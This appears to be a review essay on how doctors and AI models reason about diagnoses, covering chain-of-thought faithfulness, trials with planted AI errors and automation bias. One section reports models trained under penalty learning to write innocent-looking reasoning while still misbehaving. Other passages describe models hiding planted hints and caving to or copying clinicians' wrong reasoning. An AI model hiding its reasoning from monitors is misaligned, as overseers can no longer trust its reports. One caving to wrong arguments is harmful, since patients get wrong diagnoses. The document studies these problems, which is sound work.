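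Thinking aloud during a case should give a more accurate account of the reasoning than recalling it later. *A think-aloud study to inform the design of radiograph interpretation practice* cites evidence that people perform just as accurately when they speak their thoughts as when they work in silence. But *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of how physicians diagnose, cautions that people can report only the thoughts they attend to, so they leave out automatic ones, and that they may give respectable answers because a researcher is listening. Some recognition also happens too fast to describe. According to *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, radiologists detected abnormalities with about 70% accuracy in a fifth of a second.

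The research that made the hypothetico-deductive method famous relied on such accounts, so it probably under-reports recognition. Zaman and Srivastava make roughly the same claim about models, that the account is incomplete but not false. Doctors can also miss a decisive influence. The residents misled by the earlier banker were in much the same position as a model given a planted hint, and presumably wouldn't have mentioned the patient's job.

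### Whether machines should face a stricter rule

Barez and colleagues consider the objection that people accept a doctor's diagnosis even when the doctor can't faithfully describe the thinking behind it. They give three reasons for asking more of a model.

One argument is that people's claims in critical fields can be checked against other evidence, such as official documents and licences, whereas users often accept a model's reasoning without checking it. This is a good reason to check the model, but checking it doesn't require its reasoning to be faithful. A hospital can compare a model's claims with the patient's record and its diagnoses with what later happened to the patients, as it can with a doctor's.

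Another argument for holding models to a stricter rule than people is that researchers may lawfully inspect a model's internal activity, which they can't do to a person's thoughts. This makes a stricter rule possible but doesn't show that one is needed. Barez and colleagues concede that current inspection methods are resource-intensive and scale poorly.

The strongest reason is that developers can, deliberately or by accident, train a model to write one thing while something else determines its behaviour. In an experiment by Baker and colleagues that the paper cites, developers penalised models during training when their written reasoning revealed misbehaviour. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning and went on misbehaving. Medical school also rewards presentable explanations, but a developer can apply the same pressure over many thousands of cases, and every hospital that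 installs the model gets the same result.

A stricter rule therefore seems justified when a developer offers the model's reasoning as evidence of safety, especially if training rewarded that reasoning. The rule isn't necessary for someone who relies only on the model's measured accuracy, or for a doctor who uses an explanation as a list of claims to check.

### What training on the steps could change

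Training on hypothetico-deductive texts could make a model's reasoning more faithful. If the model writes its list of candidates before it chooses, it produces the diagnosis from text that includes the list, and it may learn to depend on that list. Training could also make the reasoning less faithful. In Sun and colleagues' training texts, the diagnosis came before the reasons, so a model that imitates them learns to justify a given diagnosis. Their rewards, which depend only on the final label, do nothing to discourage this.

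None of the three 2026 studies tested MentalSeek-Dx or Citrus, the two systems whose training followed the method most closely. The nearest evidence concerns other kinds of reasoning training, and it is mixed:

- HuatuoGPT-o1, which its developers trained on worked medical reasoning, neither mentioned the edit nor changed its answer in 80% of Xu and colleagues' cases, worse than the average. Damaging its reasoning slightly improved its accuracy.
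- A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's general reasoning did the same in only 51% of cases. But it more often changed its answer without mentioning the edit, in 36% of cases against about 17% overall.
- According to Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 itself mentioned planted hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. Other researchers who trained models specifically for consistent explanations had only partial success.

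Barez and colleagues also cite work in which models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. If that held for diagnosis, a gain in accuracy after training on reasoning steps would not be evidence that the model uses them.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take two copies of a model, one trained on the steps and one on the diagnoses alone, and give both the woman's record with the ten days rewritten as ordinary ones. They could also remove bipolar type II disorder from the first copy's list of candidates before it chose. If that copy still diagnosed bipolar type II, without adding the disorder back or giving a new reason for it, the list would have played no part in its choice.

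## Does showing the reasoning help doctors catch errors?

Written reasoning could protect patients even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, as long as doctors use it to find mistakes. US regulators rely on a similar idea when they exempt software if doctors can review the basis for its recommendations. Trials can test whether doctors do find the mistakes, and so far they give the idea only weak support. Doctors often accept wrong advice that comes with plausible reasons. In the trial that compared formats most directly, step-by-step reasoning improved doctors' accuracy but did not help them reject wrong answers any better than a diagnosis alone did.

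### Planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. Half the physicians got accurate recommendations for every case. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

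Bihorac (2026) describes one of these errors in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis*. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease in which the immune system disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The planted recommendation was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. It cited an electromyogram (a recording of the muscles' electrical activity) that the physicians had never received.

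A doctor could have caught this error by looking for the electromyogram in the case, which takes seconds and requires no knowledge of neurology. A doctor could also have worked out what findings to expect from ALS and compared them with the patient's. ALS rarely affects the eyelids, it usually gets worse over months instead of varying within a day, and it doesn't explain the antibodies. The trial's registration on MedPath describes the planned errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors, which seems fair for this one.

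Reviewers who didn't know which advice a physician had received scored the answers. Physicians with accurate advice averaged 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. These averages understate the effect of an error, because half of the second group's recommendations were sound. After statistical adjustment, the gap in reasoning scores averaged 14 points across the six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap would be about 28 points on the three altered ones. Only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

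The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may be due to the second group getting less useful help rather than being harmed by the errors. The trial shows that trained doctors miss errors, but since no group received a diagnosis without reasons, it doesn't show whether the reasons made the errors easier or harder to spot.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a warning instead of an explanation. It again used six cases with three planted errors, this time with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other language models and shown with a traffic-light colour. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is some support for grading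 machines on their confidence, since doctors did better when they could see where to be careful. But planted errors are probably easier for other models to detect than natural ones, since models that learned from similar text may make the same natural mistakes.

### Scoring doctors on the steps

The reasoning score in these trials covers much the same ground as one that Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, developed for a trial with 50 American physicians. They thought that most studies of diagnosis measured accuracy too narrowly. Their physicians filled in a grid for each case, and the researchers awarded points for its parts:

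| Part of the answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Up to three plausible diagnoses | 1 each |
| Findings that support each diagnosis | up to 2 per diagnosis |
| Findings that oppose each diagnosis | up to 2 per diagnosis |
| Final diagnosis | 2 for the best answer, 1 for a plausible or too general one |
| Up to three next steps | 0 to 2 |

This scoring method grades doctors on much the same steps that some researchers want AI to follow. The published percentages are consistent with a maximum of 19 points, with 15 for the three diagnoses and the evidence about them and only two for the final answer.

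A doctor can therefore score well with a wrong diagnosis. Suppose the 34-year-old woman's record mentions her ten days of high energy at 27, and a doctor overlooks them. The doctor lists depressive disorder, hypothyroidism and adjustment disorder, and gives good evidence for and against each, except for the missing evidence against depressive disorder. The doctor loses two points for that omission and one or two more for choosing depressive disorder as the final diagnosis. The total is at least 15 out of 19, or 79%, higher than the median in either group of Goh and colleagues' trial.

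Those medians were 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians with only their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and search engines. The difference is about half a point on the grid and could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone, with a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%. Physicians with GPT-4 gained almost nothing from it, although it could produce much better answers than theirs. However, they wrote their own prompts, and eight of the 50 physicians had never used such a model before.

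Later trials have had mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a modest benefit from GPT-4 in a trial where information arrived in stages. It suggests that gains may be larger when doctors also get AI training or use a workflow designed for collaboration.

The ALLIANCE trial, which Kremer, Schlicker and colleagues posted as a preprint on medRxiv, tested Prof. Valmed, a language model that European regulators have cleared for medical use. News reports in September 2026 said that the software had saved doctors time without making them more accurate. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 82 physicians at seven hospitals diagnosed difficult rheumatology cases before and after consulting either the software or conventional sources. Their first-choice accuracy rose from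 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% with conventional sources. They spent 94 seconds per case with the software and 206 seconds with conventional sources.

ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that Prof. Valmed also got 33.3% right on its own, so a doctor who copied its first choice would have done as well as the doctors who used it. The problem in ALLIANCE was that the advice was no better than a search engine, whereas in the trial by Goh and colleagues the advice was excellent but doctors didn't make use of it.

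### Heat maps and written explanations

Before language models, most explanations of medical AI were pictures. In a 2023 *JAMA* study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, 457 clinicians in 13 American states assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. *The Hospitalist* reports that each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from a hypothetical colleague, and judged whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without help they were right 73% of the time.

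According to PSL Hub's summary, *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), clinicians' accuracy rose by 4.4 points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, and fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. When the researchers also highlighted which parts of each X-ray had influenced the biased model, clinicians regained only a little of that accuracy. On these figures, a hospital whose tool behaved like the biased model for more than about 28% of patients would lose more accuracy than it gained.

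A heat map can show which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction, but not what the model inferred from them, so a doctor has little to check. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful*, a review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding a heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. Explanations in the terms doctors use may work better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists were significantly more accurate with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone, and that experienced dermatologists gained about as much as others.

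A larger experiment on skin disease found no such benefit from written explanations. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed 153 primary care physicians 12 images each and asked for their top three diagnoses. An image model suggested a diagnosis, either alone or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. A second model, GPT-4V, wrote the explanation to support the diagnosis the image model had already chosen, so the explanation could match the image model's reasoning only by luck.

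The physicians' first-choice accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the bare prediction and 17.7 points with the written explanation, a difference that could be due to chance. Their confidence tracked their accuracy better with written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08), which could help a doctor decide whether to refer a patient.

Xu, Hu and colleagues also report that wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy. But the physicians got only 11.5% of the images right without help, so they had little accuracy to lose, and the result is weak support for the paper's conclusion that expertise protects doctors from bad advice. Laypeople, who had an easier task and started at about 70%, lost 21 percentage points when a wrong prediction came with a written explanation and 15 when it came alone.

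Other evidence suggests that expertise only partly protects doctors from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

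### A bare answer, a list or a line of reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats for GPT-4's diagnostic advice. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The other three groups received either a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

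| Advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Followed a wrong first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and override mistakes, but the last column shows that they followed wrong advice about as often with the reasoning as with the diagnosis alone. Part of the gain came from radiologists following right advice slightly more often, and part from GPT-4 giving more right answers when it wrote out its reasoning.

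The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from the accuracy of the advice, but their results were inconsistent. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage in a regression that controlled for whether GPT-4 was right. But it had no significant advantage on the cases where GPT-4 was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Its advantage over the other two formats was also no longer significant after adjustment for the radiologists' experience and skills. With 23 to 30 radiologists in each group, the trial was too small to settle whether the format itself helped.

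The ranked list produced the most awkward result for supporters of the hypothetico-deductive method, who value a differential diagnosis partly because it keeps alternatives open. Doctors who saw the list followed a wrong first diagnosis far more often than the other groups followed wrong advice, even though the right diagnosis was second in three of the seven cases where the first was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options make a list look complete, so doctors stop thinking of others. GPT-4 also failed on different cases in each format, and its errors in the list may have been more convincing.

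The method also requires reasons for ruling candidates out, but the list gave only a brief justification for including each one. No published trial appears to have compared a bare diagnosis with a full differential that includes reasons for ruling out each alternative. The physicians who rated AegisDx's outputs for safety judged finished answers and did not use them to diagnose patients.

Reasons for ruling out other diagnoses might well help doctors more than reasons for the proposed one. The planted advice only had to mention a supporting test to argue for ALS, but it would have had to explain away the antibodies to exclude myasthenia gravis, which would have shown the doctor the decisive finding. A model could still write a plausible exclusion that left the antibodies out.

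A fairly small trial could test this by giving every group the same diagnoses, some right and some wrong, and varying only the explanation. If doctors accept 30% of wrong diagnoses without an explanation and 15% when shown the reasons for excluding alternatives, about 120 judgements of wrong diagnoses per group would usually be enough to detect the difference. If each doctor judged five wrong diagnoses, that would take 24 doctors per group, or somewhat more because one doctor's judgements tend to be similar.

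### What models do with a doctor's reasoning

Doctors who consult a model often tell it what they think first. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, measured the effect on 61 *NEJM* cases, using eight models in 21 configurations. Each model diagnosed the case alone, then again after it was given an expert's differential diagnosis and proposed next steps and told to do its own analysis. The share of answers that included at least three of the expert's diagnoses rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. For next steps, the equivalent share rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

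The models also included the right diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often. But that diagnosis was on the list they had just read, so some of the improvement came from copying.

The researchers then replaced the expert's reasoning with that of an imaginary clinician who hadn't thought of the right disease. On average, the models included the right diagnosis 5.4 percentage points less often than when they worked alone, and the drop was significant for 14 of the 21 configurations. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro with extended reasoning had no measurable drop. The imaginary clinician also proposed steps that could harm the patient. Over 20 runs of each case, GPT-4o repeated, at least once, 78% of the steps that expert raters thought could cause death, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting.

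Running a case many times and keeping only the steps that recur gives some protection. When Lopez and colleagues kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the 20 runs, the average share of potentially fatal steps that models repeated fell from 32.1% to 5.3%, while 73.1% of the helpful steps remained. In the three models tested, adding a note that the clinician wasn't confident in the reasoning recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in listing the right diagnosis.

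In a further experiment, a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis after the model had chosen the right one, so the model had to catch the error instead of the doctor. Supporting reasons can make a mistake more persuasive or easier to check, depending on the reader. GPT-5, without extended reasoning, gave up the right diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons and 16.5% when the clinician merely asserted the alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave it up less often with reasons (42.9%) than without (73.9%).

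With extended reasoning, GPT-5 kept a correct diagnosis about 93% of the time under pressure from bad arguments. But when its diagnosis was wrong and the clinician argued for the right one, it switched only about 27% of the time.

### Who should go first

If a model has read the doctor's list of diagnoses, its agreement is weak evidence that the list is right. Suppose the woman's general practitioner gives a model a list of depressive disorder, adjustment disorder and hypothyroidism, and gets the same three back. The model may mostly be repeating the list rather than giving a second opinion. Everett and colleagues saw this in a trial with 70 American physicians, which Bihorac describes. In 58 exchanges, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, and 3% when it had answered first.

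If the model answers first, it can't echo the doctor, but it may influence the doctor instead. In the skin study, the share of physicians who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 points when written explanations came before their own judgement. This is weak evidence because each condition had only about 19 physicians, so the rise corresponds to three or four people. A physician who ignored the AI would also often have counted as deferential, because at 11.5% accuracy the chance of getting two images wrong is 78%.

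Everett and colleagues found no significant difference in the physicians' reasoning scores, which averaged 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did. Bihorac also cites an experiment in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve the physicians' overall accuracy. The simplest way to guard against the doctor and the model influencing each other is to have both answer before either sees the other's list. Bihorac recommends this to hospitals that are evaluating a tool.

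An AI can also ask users to explain their reasoning instead of giving its own. In a Chinese trial by Fan and colleagues, some medical students used an AI that asked them to explain their thinking and never gave answers, while others could ask an AI for the answer. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6% of the first group correctly diagnosed a difficult new case, compared with 14.4% of the second group and 9% of those who had no AI. The test used only one case, and the analysis left out more than a fifth of the students who entered the trial.
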